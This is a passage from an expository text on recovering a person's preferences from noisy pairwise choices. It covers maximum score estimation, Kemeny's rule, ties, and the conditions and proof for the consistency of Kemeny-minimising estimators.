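where sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Every correct prediction adds 1/n to the score and every wrong one subtracts 1/n. If there are no ties, the score is therefore 1 − 2dₙ, an identity that Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019), in *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions*, use to recast maximum score as a classification problem. The weights with the highest score are the weights with the fewest contradicted choices.

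Manski's condition on the errors is another form of the general assumption. If ε has a unique median of zero and β·(x − y) is positive, the person chooses x more than half the time. The condition is on the median, not the mean, so it excludes the diner with the occasional craving, whose errors averaged zero but had a median of −2.25. The errors may otherwise have any distribution, and may be much larger for some pairs than for others. We can infer only the relative weights from the choices, because doubling every weight doesn't change the predictions.

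Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, compared maximum score with logit in simulations. An answer was positive if 1 + z + h(z)v was at least zero, where v was random noise and h(z) controlled its size. In one design, the noise grew so fast with z that the probability of a positive answer rose until z reached 0, then fell back towards one half. Logit cannot reproduce this pattern, because its probabilities only rise or only fall as z increases. Over 1,000 trials of each design, the bias in the logit estimates varied substantially with the form of the noise and the typical values of z. The biases were very close to those that Manski and Thompson calculated for an unlimited sample, so they did not come from a shortage of data. Maximum score is more robust but converges slowly, with errors that shrink like the cube root of 1/n under standard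 conditions.

Manski's 1975 article also covered choices among more than two options. A person who picks one film out of four has in effect chosen it over each of the other three, and a candidate's score is the number of these comparisons it matches. This works if a film with higher utility is always more likely to be chosen. That condition holds, for example, if swapping the errors of any two films leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

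*Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025) generalises maximum score by allowing different penalties for the two kinds of wrong prediction. The Kemeny-minimising estimator keeps the penalties equal and instead generalises maximum score by letting P contain preferences that no weighted sum of attributes can represent.

### Kemeny's voting rule

Under Kemeny's voting rule, voters rank the candidates, and the outcome is the ranking or rankings with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that only this rule satisfies three conditions. First, the rule must treat all candidates alike. Second, it must never place y directly above x if a majority prefers x to y, and if the vote between two adjacent candidates is tied, swapping them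 must give another outcome. Third, if two groups of voters, deciding separately, have some outcomes in common, the two groups voting together must produce exactly those shared outcomes.

Young and Levenglick call the last condition consistency, but it is unrelated to convergence to a true preference. The estimator also satisfies this condition, because disagreement counts add up across sets of choices. If a preference has the lowest count in both Monday's and Tuesday's choices, it has the lowest count in the combined choices. The estimator need not treat all options alike, though, since the analyst may restrict P to preferences that rank more money above less.

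Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, distinguish voting to reach a compromise between people's tastes from voting to make an objectively correct decision. In a compromise there is no true ranking to estimate, so if three of ten friends like Thai food best, they are not mistaken. The Marquis de Condorcet was concerned with correct decisions in 1785 when he treated votes as fallible judgements about a correct ranking. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that Condorcet's method for finding the most likely ranking, correctly applied, is Kemeny's rule. Kemeny's rule is also the maximum likelihood method in the Mallows model, in which a voter submits a given ranking with probability proportional to φ^K. K is the number of pairs that the submitted ranking puts in the wrong order, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that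 plays the same role as e/(1 − e) in the constant-error-rate model.

Young also pointed out that the option at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the option most likely to be best. When voters are right only slightly more than half the time, the option most likely to be best is the winner under Borda's rule, which adds up each option's wins across all its comparisons. An adviser who only has to recommend one option may therefore want a different estimator. In the three-option example, both methods put a first, since it has 12 wins and b and c have 9 each.

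The data also differ, because a voter who submits a ranking cannot contradict themselves, whereas one person answering separate questions can. The record in the example could not have come from ten voters with strict rankings, because the shares 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 sum to 2.1, and the triangle inequality allows at most 2. Kemeny's count still applies to such a record because it depends only on how often each option beats each other option. George and Dimitrakakis (2023) make this observation in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* and apply the count to incomplete and intransitive votes for the same reason.

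### Other measures of inconsistency

Economists have also counted contradictions to measure how far a person departs from rational choice. In 1985 Houtman and Maks proposed finding the largest set of a person's choices that a single preference can explain, and counting the choices left over. In 2015 Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed the swaps index. For each choice from a menu, they count the available options that a candidate ranking places above the chosen one. They then find the ranking with the smallest total, and use that total to measure irrationality and the ranking as a guide to the person's welfare.

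When every menu has two options and P contains all strict orderings, both methods give the Kemeny-minimising estimate. In the example, Houtman and Maks's method would discard 11 of the 30 choices, and the total number of swaps is also 11. The two measures differ on larger menus. If a person chooses the third-best of five dishes, that counts as two swaps, because two better dishes were available, but only one discarded choice.

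The minimum count is a poor measure of rationality unless we compare it with what chance would produce. A person who tossed a coin for all 30 questions in the example would get a minimum count of 11.5 on average, and would get the observed count of 11 or lower about 45% of the time. With six orderings to choose from, one usually fits random answers fairly well. A richer class fits them even better, which makes a low count weaker evidence of rationality.

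Yoram Halevy, Dotan Persitz and Lanny Zrill took a related approach to consumer demand in 2018. Their method also chooses the preference that is least incompatible with the data, but it requires purchases from budgets and measures incompatibility in money. It splits the misfit into a part that arises because no utility function could explain the purchases and a part that arises because the analyst considered only a narrow family of utility functions. We can split the 11 contradictions in the example similarly. Any relation that ranks each pair strictly must contradict at least 9 choices, and requiring transitivity adds the other 2.

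Unlike a count of contradictions, a money measure distinguishes small mistakes from large ones. The shopper who bought apples and pears at the wrong prices wasted a third of the budget, but one who overspent by a cent would add just as much to the count. Pairwise choices have no budget to provide such a scale, so an analyst who wanted to weight mistakes by their seriousness would first have to assume how much utility was lost in each one.

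### Ties between estimates

Several preferences may tie for the lowest count. If the person in the example had chosen b over c six times instead of seven, abc and cab would each have contradicted 12 choices. Chambers and colleagues let the analyst pick any minimiser, and their convergence result holds for every choice of minimiser.

When the class of preferences is continuous, several preferences usually tie for the minimum. Suppose an analyst measures how much a person values a dollar in a month's time by offering $10 in a month against $6, $7, $8 or $9 today. The person takes the $7 and the $9 but waits for the $10 when offered $6 or $8. If utility is proportional to money, a value between 60 and 70 cents contradicts only the refusal of $8, and a value between 80 and 90 cents contradicts only the acceptance of $7. The average of all these minimisers is 75 cents, which contradicts both choices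 and so fits worse than any of them. Manski and Thompson's program instead took the midpoint of a single interval of maximisers, and could also report the full set.

Some ties persist even with unlimited data. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, study maximum score when the attributes take only discrete values, such as the number of rooms in a flat. The weights that still tie for the highest score can then include some that are incompatible with the choice probabilities. This can happen if the person chooses each of two flats exactly half the time. Under Manski's assumptions, that frequency implies that the flats are equally good, but every ranking of the two gets the same score.

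Near-ties make the estimated ordering fragile. George and Dimitrakakis prove that when the true frequencies are close to one half, an arbitrarily small error in measuring them can reverse the whole Kemeny ranking. The expected number of disagreements is much more stable, since the reversed ranking predicts choices almost as well as the correct one.

### What the analyst need not know

The estimator's main advantage is that the analyst can use it without knowing q or the sampling distribution λ. A logit model requires a formula for q, and the formula may be wrong. The sampling distribution is just as hard to know when the questions arise outside a laboratory, for example when a legislator votes on whatever bills reach the floor.

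The analyst does have to specify P, and if no preference in P fits the person's majorities, the estimate depends on how often each question is asked. Suppose the frequencies in the three-option example are the person's true choice probabilities, so that their preference is cyclic. If the analyst asks about a and c 30 times instead of 10, we would expect the person to choose c 18 times. The ordering abc then contradicts 23 choices and cab only 21, so the estimate changes from abc to cab even though the person's choice probabilities are the same.

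## Conditions under which choices identify a preference

An analyst cannot expect to find a person's true preference if it lies outside the class P. Even if P contains it, more data may not bring the estimate closer to it. Chambers and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true preference under conditions on the set of options, the preferences in P, and the distribution λ from which the analyst draws the questions.

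### When two preferences are close

Suppose the options are drinks whose sweetness runs from 0 to 1. We can again treat each preference as the region of points (x, y) in the unit square with x ≽ y. For a person who always prefers the sweeter drink, the region is the triangle on and below the diagonal. For a person who prefers whichever drink is closer to an ideal sweetness of 0.95, the region is the same triangle, except that a small piece is missing near the corner (1, 1) and another small piece is added above the diagonal.

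The Hausdorff distance between two regions is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point in the other. Here the greatest distance is from (0.9, 1), which lies only in the second person's region because the second person is indifferent between drinks of sweetness 0.9 and 1, while the first strictly prefers the sweeter one. The nearest point in the triangle is (0.95, 0.95), about 0.07 away. As the second person's ideal sweetness rises towards 1, this distance shrinks to zero, so the second person's preferences converge to the preference for sweeter drinks.

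The Hausdorff distance works well if the set of options is compact, which for drinks or baskets means that it is bounded and includes its edges. It is too strict when the options have no upper limit. For example, suppose that a sequence of people have ideal wealths of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and so on. For any two fixed amounts, everyone far enough along the sequence prefers the larger one, so the preferences ought to converge to "more is better". But the person whose ideal is $n million prefers that amount to every larger one, however large, so their region is infinitely far from the region for "more is better".

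Economists therefore use closed convergence, which Yakar Kannai and Werner Hildenbrand introduced for preferences in 1970. A sequence of preferences ≽ₙ converges to ≽* if

1. every pair (x, y) with x ≽* y is the limit of pairs (xₙ, yₙ) with xₙ ≽ₙ yₙ, and
2. every limit of such pairs, even along a subsequence, satisfies x ≽* y.

The regions eventually come close to every point of the limiting region and stay away from every point outside it. On a compact set of options, this is the same as the Hausdorff distance going to zero. On the other option sets in the theory, a different distance measures this convergence, so we can still ask for an estimate within η of the truth.

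Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, justify closed convergence by what it implies for behaviour. If a person strictly prefers x to y, then anyone with a close enough preference also strictly prefers x′ to y′ whenever x′ is close enough to x and y′ to y. For locally strict preferences over baskets of goods, closed convergence is the least demanding notion of closeness with this property.

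### The set of options

Chambers and colleagues require the set of options X to be separable, locally compact and completely metrizable. Baskets of goods and lotteries over a fixed list of prizes meet all three requirements.

X is separable if some countable list of options comes arbitrarily close to every option. This fails if there is a continuum of options and no two of them are close to each other. Even an infinite list of questions then misses most of the options, and we learn nothing from the answers about the options it misses.

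X is locally compact if every option has a neighbourhood in which any sequence of options has a convergent subsequence. Spaces of infinite income streams are usually not locally compact. For example, under the usual Euclidean distance, the streams that pay $1 in a single year and nothing in any other are all at distance 1 from the stream that pays nothing, but any two of them are √2 apart, so no subsequence converges. *Continuity of equilibria in spaces of Bochner and Gel'fand economies* (2026) studies such spaces and still uses closed convergence for preferences, but defines it with a weaker notion of closeness between options.

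X is completely metrizable if we can measure distance so that any sequence of options that get ever closer to one another converges to an option in X. The set of fractions is not completely metrizable, since a sequence of fractions can converge to √2, which is not a fraction. The set of strictly positive quantities is completely metrizable, although the sequence 1, ½, ¼ and so on approaches 0, which is not in the set. If we measure distance between the logarithms of the quantities instead, consecutive terms stay equally far apart, so the sequence no longer closes in on a missing option.

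### Local strictness

A preference is locally strict if, whenever x ≽ y, there are options x′ and y′, as close as we like to x and y, with x′ ≻ y′. Border and Segal (1994) introduced the condition in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, which shows that certain preferences come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an unlikely event.

Local strictness rules out broad bands of indifference. Suppose one person always prefers the sweeter drink, and another does so up to a sweetness of 0.8 but is indifferent between all drinks above that. The second preference is not locally strict, because every pair near (0.85, 0.9) is a tie. If the first person never makes a mistake, their choices are consistent with both preferences, which are 0.14 apart, and more data cannot rule out the wrong one. If the person does make mistakes, the estimator will tend to select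 the wrong one, because a mistake between two very sweet drinks counts against the true preference but not against the preference that treats them as equal.

Two different locally strict preferences disagree on an open set of pairs. Suppose Ann finds x at least as good as y, while Ben strictly prefers y. By continuity, Ben also strictly prefers y′ to x′ for every pair (x′, y′) close enough to (x, y). Because Ann's preference is locally strict, she strictly prefers x′ to y′ for at least one of those pairs, and by continuity for all pairs close enough to that one. Asking Ann and Ben to choose from pairs in this set can therefore eventually distinguish their preferences.

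Consumer theory more often assumes local nonsatiation, which means that every option has a better one nearby. *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand* (Border, 2019) shows that this holds for anyone who strictly prefers more of every good, since adding a small amount λ of each of n goods gives a better basket at a distance of λ√n. For transitive preferences, local nonsatiation implies local strictness, because if x ≽ y and x′ is slightly better than x, then x′ ≻ y. Local strictness does not imply local nonsatiation. If a person's ideal sweetness is 0.5, no drink is better than the ideal one, but the preference is still locally strict because there are worse drinks nearby.

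If a continuous utility function u represents the preference, local strictness fails exactly when u has a local maximum x and a local minimum y with u(x) = u(y). For any other pair with x ≽ y, either x is already strictly better or we can get a strict preference by making x slightly better or y slightly worse. A flat stretch of u always violates the condition, because each point inside it is both a local maximum and a local minimum.

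### A closed class

The class P must also be closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Every preference in P must be locally strict, so these limits must be locally strict too.

The class of all locally strict preferences is not closed. The earlier example of an error-free person who prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and never gets a question about 0 itself, shows what can go wrong. For k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, Chambers and colleagues let

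uₖ(x) = 1 − kx for x ≤ 1/k, and uₖ(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) for x > 1/k.

This function equals 1 at 0, falls to 0 at 1/k, and rises back to 1 at 1. It represents a locally strict preference because its peaks have height 1 and its only valley has height 0. It increases from 1/k to 1, so it agrees with every answer until a number below 1/k appears. Choosing a larger k then restores the agreement.

The chance that uₖ ranks a uniformly drawn pair wrongly is exactly 1/k, but every uₖ gives 0 and 1 the same utility and so stays 0.71 away from the true preference. As k grows, the preferences converge to the wrong relation, in which x ≽ y if x ≥ y or x = 0, so 0 is exactly as good as every other number. This relation is not locally strict, because 0 is at least as good as 1 but no number near 0 is strictly better than any number near 1. It ranks every pair without a 0 correctly, so an analyst can never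 detect the error from choices between uniformly drawn pairs.

Fitted preferences can even converge to total indifference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) prove this in *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"* for any transitive, locally strict preference on the numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose again that the person prefers larger numbers, and that the questions so far have used 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Utilities that rise from −½ to ½ over these 101 numbers fit every answer. Between each number and the next, utility can rise to 1 a third of the way along and fall to −1 two thirds of the way along, with straight lines joining these points.

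The resulting preference is locally strict, since no peak is level with a valley. But every number x has a spike within 0.007 of it, and the top of a spike is at least as good as anything else. Every point (x, y) in the square therefore lies within 0.007 of the candidate's region, so the candidate is almost indistinguishable from total indifference. As the questions fill in the interval, the spikes get closer together and this distance shrinks to zero.

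The candidate fits all the data but gives no information about options that have not come up. If we had the answers to every question in an infinite sequence that covers the interval, only the true preference would fit. Closedness is therefore needed to estimate the preference from finite data, though not to identify it from infinite data. Mistakes make the problem worse. For many common sets of options, any finite list of answers, even one with mistakes, fits some locally strict preference, so the minimum disagreement count over this class is always zero and uninformative.

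A limit of locally strict preferences can also fail to be locally strict without any spikes. Chambers and colleagues give an example in *Preference Identification* where the options lie in two intervals, from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. Utility has a peak of height 1/n at −2 and a valley of height −1/n at 2. The preference is locally strict for every n, but not in the limit, where the peak and the valley both have height 0.

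Adding the missing limits doesn't fix such a class, because those limits are not locally strict. The analyst has to make P smaller, for example by admitting only preferences for larger numbers or by bounding how steep a utility function can be. A bound on steepness excludes uₖ for large k, because the slope of uₖ near 0 is −k.

### The questions

The theory assumes that the analyst draws the two options in each question independently from λ. It also requires λ to have full support, which means that every nonempty open set of options has positive probability.

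If the analyst only offers drinks with a sweetness below 0.5, a person who always likes sweeter drinks and a person with an ideal of 0.75 will give the same answers, apart from mistakes, although their preferences are about 0.35 apart. The analyst can also fail to identify a preference when every drink appears in some question. Suppose a person's ideal is 0.5 and every question compares two drinks on the same side of it. The analyst will learn that 0.4 is better than 0.3 and that 0.6 is better than 0.7, but not whether 0.4 is better than 0.7. Independent draws avoid this problem because they produce every kind of pair.

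Some classes of preferences can be identified from fewer questions. Under expected utility with three prizes, the lotteries form a triangle and the indifference curves are parallel straight lines. Choices between lotteries in any small disc inside the triangle determine the slope of these lines and which direction is better, and therefore the whole preference.

The distribution must also assign probability zero to ties under every preference in P, not only the true one. This means no single option can have positive probability, because the analyst might draw it twice and every option ties with itself.

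Ties can cause trouble even if all the preferences are locally strict and λ has full support. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1, and quantities are divisible. The analyst draws half of the baskets uniformly from those with up to ten apples and up to ten pears, and the other half uniformly from those that cost exactly $10. The person thinks an apple is worth three pears, and picks the better basket 60% of the time. The true preference then contradicts 40% of the choices on average.

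One candidate preference treats an apple as worth two pears. It is indifferent between all baskets that cost $10, so no choice between two of them can contradict it. Such choices make up a quarter of the data. Among the other pairs, it differs from the true preference on only about 5%. In total it contradicts about 31% of the choices, fewer than the true preference does, so the estimator selects it instead. This error becomes more likely as the sample grows.

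The problem disappears if λ has a density, so that it does not concentrate probability on any line. If a person has a transitive preference and strictly prefers more of every good, they can be indifferent between a given basket and at most one basket on any line along which all quantities rise by equal amounts. Ties therefore have probability zero.

Closedness and full support are sufficient for the estimator to converge, but not necessary. The *Supplement* treats classes of preferences over baskets that have a finite VC dimension and are determined by how they rank the baskets in some bounded region. The analyst can then limit the questions to a slightly larger region, and P need not be closed. If the preferences are transitive and monotone, and the better basket's advantage does not shrink too quickly as two baskets become more similar, any candidate that is far from the true preference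 within the region predicts choices noticeably worse than the true preference does.

### Finite sets of options

No preference on a finite set is locally strict. Every option x is at least as good as itself, so local strictness requires a pair near (x, x) whose first option is strictly better than its second. But in a finite set the only pair close enough to (x, x) is (x, x) itself. One isolated option is enough to violate local strictness, so it also fails if we add "no drink" to the drinks of varying sweetness.

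The theory therefore does not cover the ranking of ten films or ten job candidates, but a simpler argument does. Suppose the person has a strict ranking, P consists of all the strict rankings, and the analyst asks about every pair t times and gets independent answers. The person chooses the better option more than half the time on each pair. Since there are finitely many pairs, there is a smallest such probability, which we can write as ½ + γ with γ > 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the better option fails to win a majority on a given pair with probability at most exp(−2γ²t). With m options, the chance that this happens on any pair is at most

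[m(m − 1)/2] × exp(−2γ²t),

which goes to zero as t grows.

If most choices on each pair favour the better option, the true ranking contradicts only the minority choices. Any other ranking reverses at least one pair and so contradicts more choices, which makes the true ranking the unique Kemeny-minimising estimate. For this to hold, P must exclude rankings with ties, since no choice can contradict a tie. With ten options and a person who picks the better option at least 60% of the time, 341 answers on each of the 45 pairs are enough for the estimate to match the true ranking with probability 95%. If the person picks the better option at least 80% of the time, 38 answers per pair are enough.

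### Classes that satisfy the conditions

Border and Segal proved a theorem that often removes the need to check directly whether a class of preferences is closed. If continuous utility functions converge to u, uniformly on every compact set of options, and u represents a locally strict preference, then the preferences they represent converge to the one that u represents. This can fail if u's preference is not locally strict. For example, the functions x/n all represent a preference for larger numbers, but they converge to the zero function, which represents total indifference. The theorem implies that P is closed if it comes from a compact set of continuous utility functions and all its preferences are locally strict.

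Expected-utility preferences meet these requirements, provided the person is not indifferent among all lotteries. Such a person ranks lotteries over d prizes by v·p, where p is the vector of the prizes' probabilities and v is the vector of their utilities. Suppose p ≽ p′, and choose any two lotteries r and r′ with r ≻ r′. If we mix a small amount of r into p and the same amount of r′ into p′, the first mixture is strictly better than the second, so the preference is locally strict.

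To show that the class is closed, we can rescale v so that its entries sum to zero and its length is 1, which does not change the preference. For prizes of $0, $50 and $100, a risk-neutral person has v = (−0.71, 0, 0.71). The rescaled lists form a compact set, and because they all have length 1, no sequence of these preferences converges to total indifference. Each preference corresponds to exactly one such list, so the analyst can measure the error of an estimate by the ordinary distance between the estimated list and the true one.

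Discounted utility meets the requirements if marginal utility has bounds. Let a person consume xᵢ at date i and rank such plans by Σ δᵢv(xᵢ), where each discount factor δᵢ lies between some small positive number and 1. Chambers and colleagues assume that there are positive numbers a and b with

a(y − x) ≤ v(y) − v(x) ≤ b(y − x) whenever x < y.

The lower bound ensures that a little more consumption at every date is always better, which makes the preferences locally strict. It also keeps limits of these utility functions from having flat stretches. The upper bound keeps their slopes from growing without limit. If we set v(0) = 0, which changes no preference, these utility functions form a compact set. The bounds exclude some familiar functions, such as √x, whose slope is infinite at 0 and falls towards zero as x grows. √x qualifies only on a limited range, such as from 1 to 100, where its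 slope stays between 0.05 and 0.5.

We can also define a class of preferences without utility functions, by requiring everyone to agree on certain comparisons. For baskets with positive quantities of every good, we might require that a person strictly prefers x to y whenever x contains more of *every* good. Every basket has slightly larger and slightly smaller baskets near it, so such a preference is locally strict if it is also suitably transitive.

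Requiring a strict preference whenever x contains more of one good and no less of the others would be too strong, because the class of preferences that satisfy this requirement is not closed. Suppose a person values a pear at 1/n of an apple. For every n, this person strictly prefers a basket with an extra pear, but in the limit only apples count and an extra pear makes no difference. The limiting preference therefore violates the stronger requirement, though it still satisfies the weaker one. The same approach works for lotteries over money, where everyone prefers a lottery that gives better chances of reaching every prize above the lowest, and for income streams, where everyone prefers to have received more in total by every date.

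### Transitive estimates with a non-transitive limit

Monotone preferences that are transitive in the ordinary sense don't form a closed class. *A note on the space of preference relations* (Grodal, 1974) gives an example of a limit of such preferences that is not transitive. In the example, many indifference curves over baskets of two goods pass through the point (½, ½). One of these curves might also pass through (0.4, 0.7), and another through (0.4, 0.6). A person with this preference is indifferent between (½, ½) and each of the other two baskets, but strictly prefers (0.4, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.6), so indifference is not transitive.

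After the analyst has asked any finite number of questions that do not involve (½, ½), some small disc around this point contains none of the baskets in those questions. Inside the disc, we can redraw the curves so that they pass close to one another without touching. This gives a transitive preference that agrees with the original, non-transitive one on every question so far. As the analyst asks more questions, the disc shrinks, and the transitive preferences converge to the original.

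Strict preference remains transitive in the limit, even if weak preference does not. Suppose that transitive preferences ≽ₙ converge to a relation with x ≻ y and y ≻ z but z ≽ x. Then there are options xₙ and zₙ, converging to x and z, with zₙ ≽ₙ xₙ. For each n, either zₙ ≽ₙ y or y ≽ₙ xₙ, since otherwise transitivity would give xₙ ≻ₙ zₙ. One of the two must hold for infinitely many n, so in the limit z ≽ y or y ≽ x, which contradicts the assumption. A continuous relation whose strict part is transitive still has a best option in every compact set, which is often all an adviser needs.

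One solution is to enlarge the class. Chambers and colleagues call a preference Grodal-transitive if x ≽ y ≻ z ≽ w implies x ≽ w. Grodal's limiting preference satisfies this condition. The Grodal-transitive preferences that strictly favour more of every good form a closed class of locally strict preferences. If the true preference is transitive, the estimates still converge to it, although an estimate may itself violate transitivity.

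To guarantee a transitive limit, an analyst can instead use a Lipschitz condition, which requires utility to rise by at least a and at most b for each extra unit of any good. Once we fix the utility of the empty basket, these utility functions also form a compact set, so the limit has a utility function and is therefore transitive. The bounds prevent two indifference curves from getting arbitrarily close. If a = 1 and b = 2, the baskets (0.4, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6) differ in utility by at least 0.1. Utility is constant along each basket's indifference curve, so the two curves differ in utility by the same amount everywhere. Since an extra unit of the second good adds at most 2, the vertical distance between the curves is always at least 0.05.

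## Why the estimator is consistent

Chambers and colleagues use these conditions to prove two convergence theorems, one for a person who never makes a mistake and one for a person who makes random mistakes.

### A person who never makes a mistake

In the error-free theorem, the analyst chooses the questions and keeps adding new ones. The growing experiment must be exhaustive, which means that its options come arbitrarily close to every option in X and that any two of them eventually appear together in a question. For drinks of varying sweetness, the analyst could work through all pairs of fractions between 0 and 1.

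Suppose that after each answer, at least one preference in P agrees with all the answers so far, and the analyst picks any such preference. If X and P meet the conditions, the analyst's picks converge to a preference in P, and the limit does not depend on which preferences the analyst picked. If the person has been choosing according to a preference in P, the limit is that preference.

For example, let P contain the preferences of people who have an ideal sweetness between 0 and 1 and prefer whichever drink is closer to it. If a person chooses a sweetness of 0.3 over 0.5, their ideal is at most 0.4, the midpoint of the two. If they also choose 0.3 over 0.2, their ideal is at least 0.25. The ideals that fit the choices form an interval, and each new choice either shrinks this interval or leaves it unchanged.

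The general proof works the same way. Let Pₙ be the set of preferences in P that agree with the first n answers. These sets are nested, since a new answer can only remove preferences. Each is closed, because if x ≽ₖ y for every preference ≽ₖ in a convergent sequence, then the limit ≽ has x ≽ y. The conditions on X ensure that every sequence of continuous relations has a convergent subsequence, so the space of these relations is compact. P is a closed subset of this space, so it is compact too. Nested, nonempty, closed subsets of a compact set always have a member in common, so at least one preference agrees with all the answers.

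Only one preference can belong to every Pₙ. Two different locally strict preferences rank some open set of pairs in opposite orders, and an exhaustive experiment eventually includes a pair from that set. The person's answer to that pair contradicts one of the two preferences. The picks also converge to the one preference that remains. If infinitely many of them were at least η away from it, a subsequence would converge to a different preference that also belongs to every Pₙ, which is impossible.

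### Excess disagreement

This argument fails if the person makes mistakes, because one wrong answer can remove the true preference from Pₙ. Chambers and colleagues' second theorem therefore concerns the Kemeny-minimising estimate. If X, P and λ meet the conditions and the true preference ≽* belongs to P, then for every η > 0 the probability that the estimate lies within η of ≽* approaches 1 as n grows.

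The proof uses a standard result that Newey and McFadden call the basic consistency theorem in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list its four requirements: the true value must be the only minimiser of the expected criterion, the set of candidates must be compact, the expected criterion must be continuous, and the sample criterion must converge to it uniformly. Here the sample criterion is dₙ(≽), the share of the n choices that contradict the candidate ≽. Its expected value, D(≽), is the probability that the person's choice on a random question contradicts ≽.

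To compare D(≽) with D(≽*), take a pair in which the person prefers x to y and chooses x with probability q. If the candidate also ranks x above y, the choice contradicts both preferences with the same probability, 1 − q. If the candidate ranks y above x, the choice contradicts the candidate with probability q and the true preference with probability 1 − q, a difference of 2q − 1. Averaging over random pairs gives the excess disagreement:

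D(≽) − D(≽*) = E[(2q − 1) · 1{≽ and ≽* rank the pair in opposite orders}].

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Ties have probability zero, so we can ignore them. Otherwise a candidate ordering could gain an advantage of 1 − q on any pair it ranked as tied.

In the drinks example, a person with ideal t and a candidate with ideal s rank two drinks in opposite orders exactly when their midpoint lies between s and t. Suppose the analyst draws the drinks uniformly, the true ideal is 0.5, and the person chooses the better drink 80% of the time. The drinks' midpoint falls between 0.5 and 0.7 for 32% of pairs, so a candidate with ideal 0.7 has an excess disagreement of 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192. The person's choices contradict the true preference 20% of the time and this candidate 39.2% of the time.

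Excess disagreement is positive for every candidate other than the true preference. As in the error-free case, any such candidate and the true preference rank some open set of pairs in opposite orders. This set has positive probability because λ has full support and the analyst draws the two options independently. On these pairs 2q − 1 is positive, because the person chooses the better option more than half the time. The true preference is therefore the unique minimiser of D.

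Chambers and colleagues write this gap using a measure μ that counts each pair in one order only, so their gap is half the excess disagreement, or 0.096 in the example. The factor of two changes the constants in the later bounds but not the rates.

### Continuity and compactness

The next step is to show that D is continuous, meaning that similar preferences have similar expected disagreement. Suppose the preferences ≽ₖ converge to ≽. If x ≻ y, then x ≻ₖ y for all large enough k, so the person's choice from {x, y} eventually contradicts ≽ₖ exactly when it contradicts ≽. This holds for every pair except ties, which have probability zero, so D(≽ₖ) converges to D(≽).

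This step depends on the assumption about ties. In the earlier example of apples and pears, the candidate that values an apple at two pears has an expected disagreement of only about 31%, because it is indifferent between all baskets that cost $10. If we raise its value of an apple very slightly, it ranks these baskets as the person does, and its expected disagreement jumps to about 41%. If we lower the value slightly, it ranks them in the opposite order, and its expected disagreement jumps to about 46%.

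The class P is compact for the same reason as in the error-free theorem. Compactness follows from how we measure closeness between preferences, together with the conditions on X and the assumption that P is closed. In many other nonparametric problems, the analyst has to assume compactness separately. This kind of proof also works when the unknown is not a list of numbers, and *M-estimators and their consistency* (2003) treats estimators whose unknown is a point in a general metric space.

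The candidates at distance η or more from ≽* form a compact set, so the continuous function D has a minimum on it. The minimum belongs to some candidate other than ≽*, so it exceeds D(≽*) by a positive gap g. In the drinks example, with η = 0.2, the closest competitors have ideals of 0.3 and 0.7, and g = 0.192. If P were not closed, g could be zero. For example, if the person errs at a constant rate e, the earlier utility functions uₖ, which ranked 0 as highly as 1, have an excess disagreement of (1 − 2e)/k. This shrinks to zero as k grows, although they all stay equally far from the true preference.

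### Uniform convergence

By the law of large numbers, dₙ(≽) approaches D(≽) for any fixed candidate ≽. But the estimator minimises dₙ over the whole class, and a rich class might contain, for each sample, a candidate that happens to fit that sample's noise. We therefore need the largest difference between dₙ and D over all candidates to go to zero.

Take a candidate c and a small ball of preferences around it, and say that the ball splits a pair if its members do not all rank the pair strictly in the same order. All preferences close enough to c agree with c on any given pair that c ranks strictly. The probability that the ball splits a random pair therefore goes to zero as the ball shrinks, and we can make the ball small enough that this probability is below some ε > 0. Then three things hold for every preference ≽ in the ball:

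1. D(≽) is within ε of D(c), because ≽ and c can differ only on pairs that the ball splits.
2. With high probability in a large sample, dₙ(c) is within ε of D(c).
3. With high probability in a large sample, the ball splits fewer than a share 2ε of the pairs, so dₙ(≽) is within 2ε of dₙ(c).

Together these imply that dₙ(≽) is within 4ε of D(≽) for every ≽ in the ball. Since P is compact, finitely many such balls cover it, so in a large enough sample the bound holds on all of them at once with probability close to 1. In the drinks example, 50 balls of radius 0.01 cover the ideals from 0 to 1, and each splits at most 4% of pairs.

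This step uses compactness, the assumption about ties, and the independence of the questions and answers. It does not require dₙ to be smooth, which is useful because a disagreement count jumps whenever a candidate reverses a pair. *Some asymptotic theorems*, a set of UW-Madison lecture notes, gives a general version that covers the maximum score estimator because it does not require smoothness either.

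### Why the minimisers converge

Now suppose that dₙ is within g/2 of D for every candidate. Any candidate ≽ at distance η or more from the true preference then satisfies

dₙ(≽) > D(≽) − g/2 ≥ D(≽*) + g/2 > dₙ(≽*).

Such a candidate contradicts more of the recorded choices than the true preference does, so it cannot be the estimate. By uniform convergence, the probability that this holds approaches 1, which proves the theorem. In the drinks example, the estimated ideal is within 0.2 of the true one whenever every candidate's share of contradicted choices is within 0.096 of its expected value.

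The analyst does not need to find an exact minimiser. UW-Madison's *Consistency of Extremum Estimators* requires only that an estimator come within a vanishing amount of the minimum. Suppose a computer search returns an ordering that contradicts √n more of the n choices than the exact minimiser does. With 10,000 choices, that is 100 extra contradictions, or 1%. This percentage shrinks as n grows, so the estimates still converge to the true preference.

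### A class with infinite VC dimension

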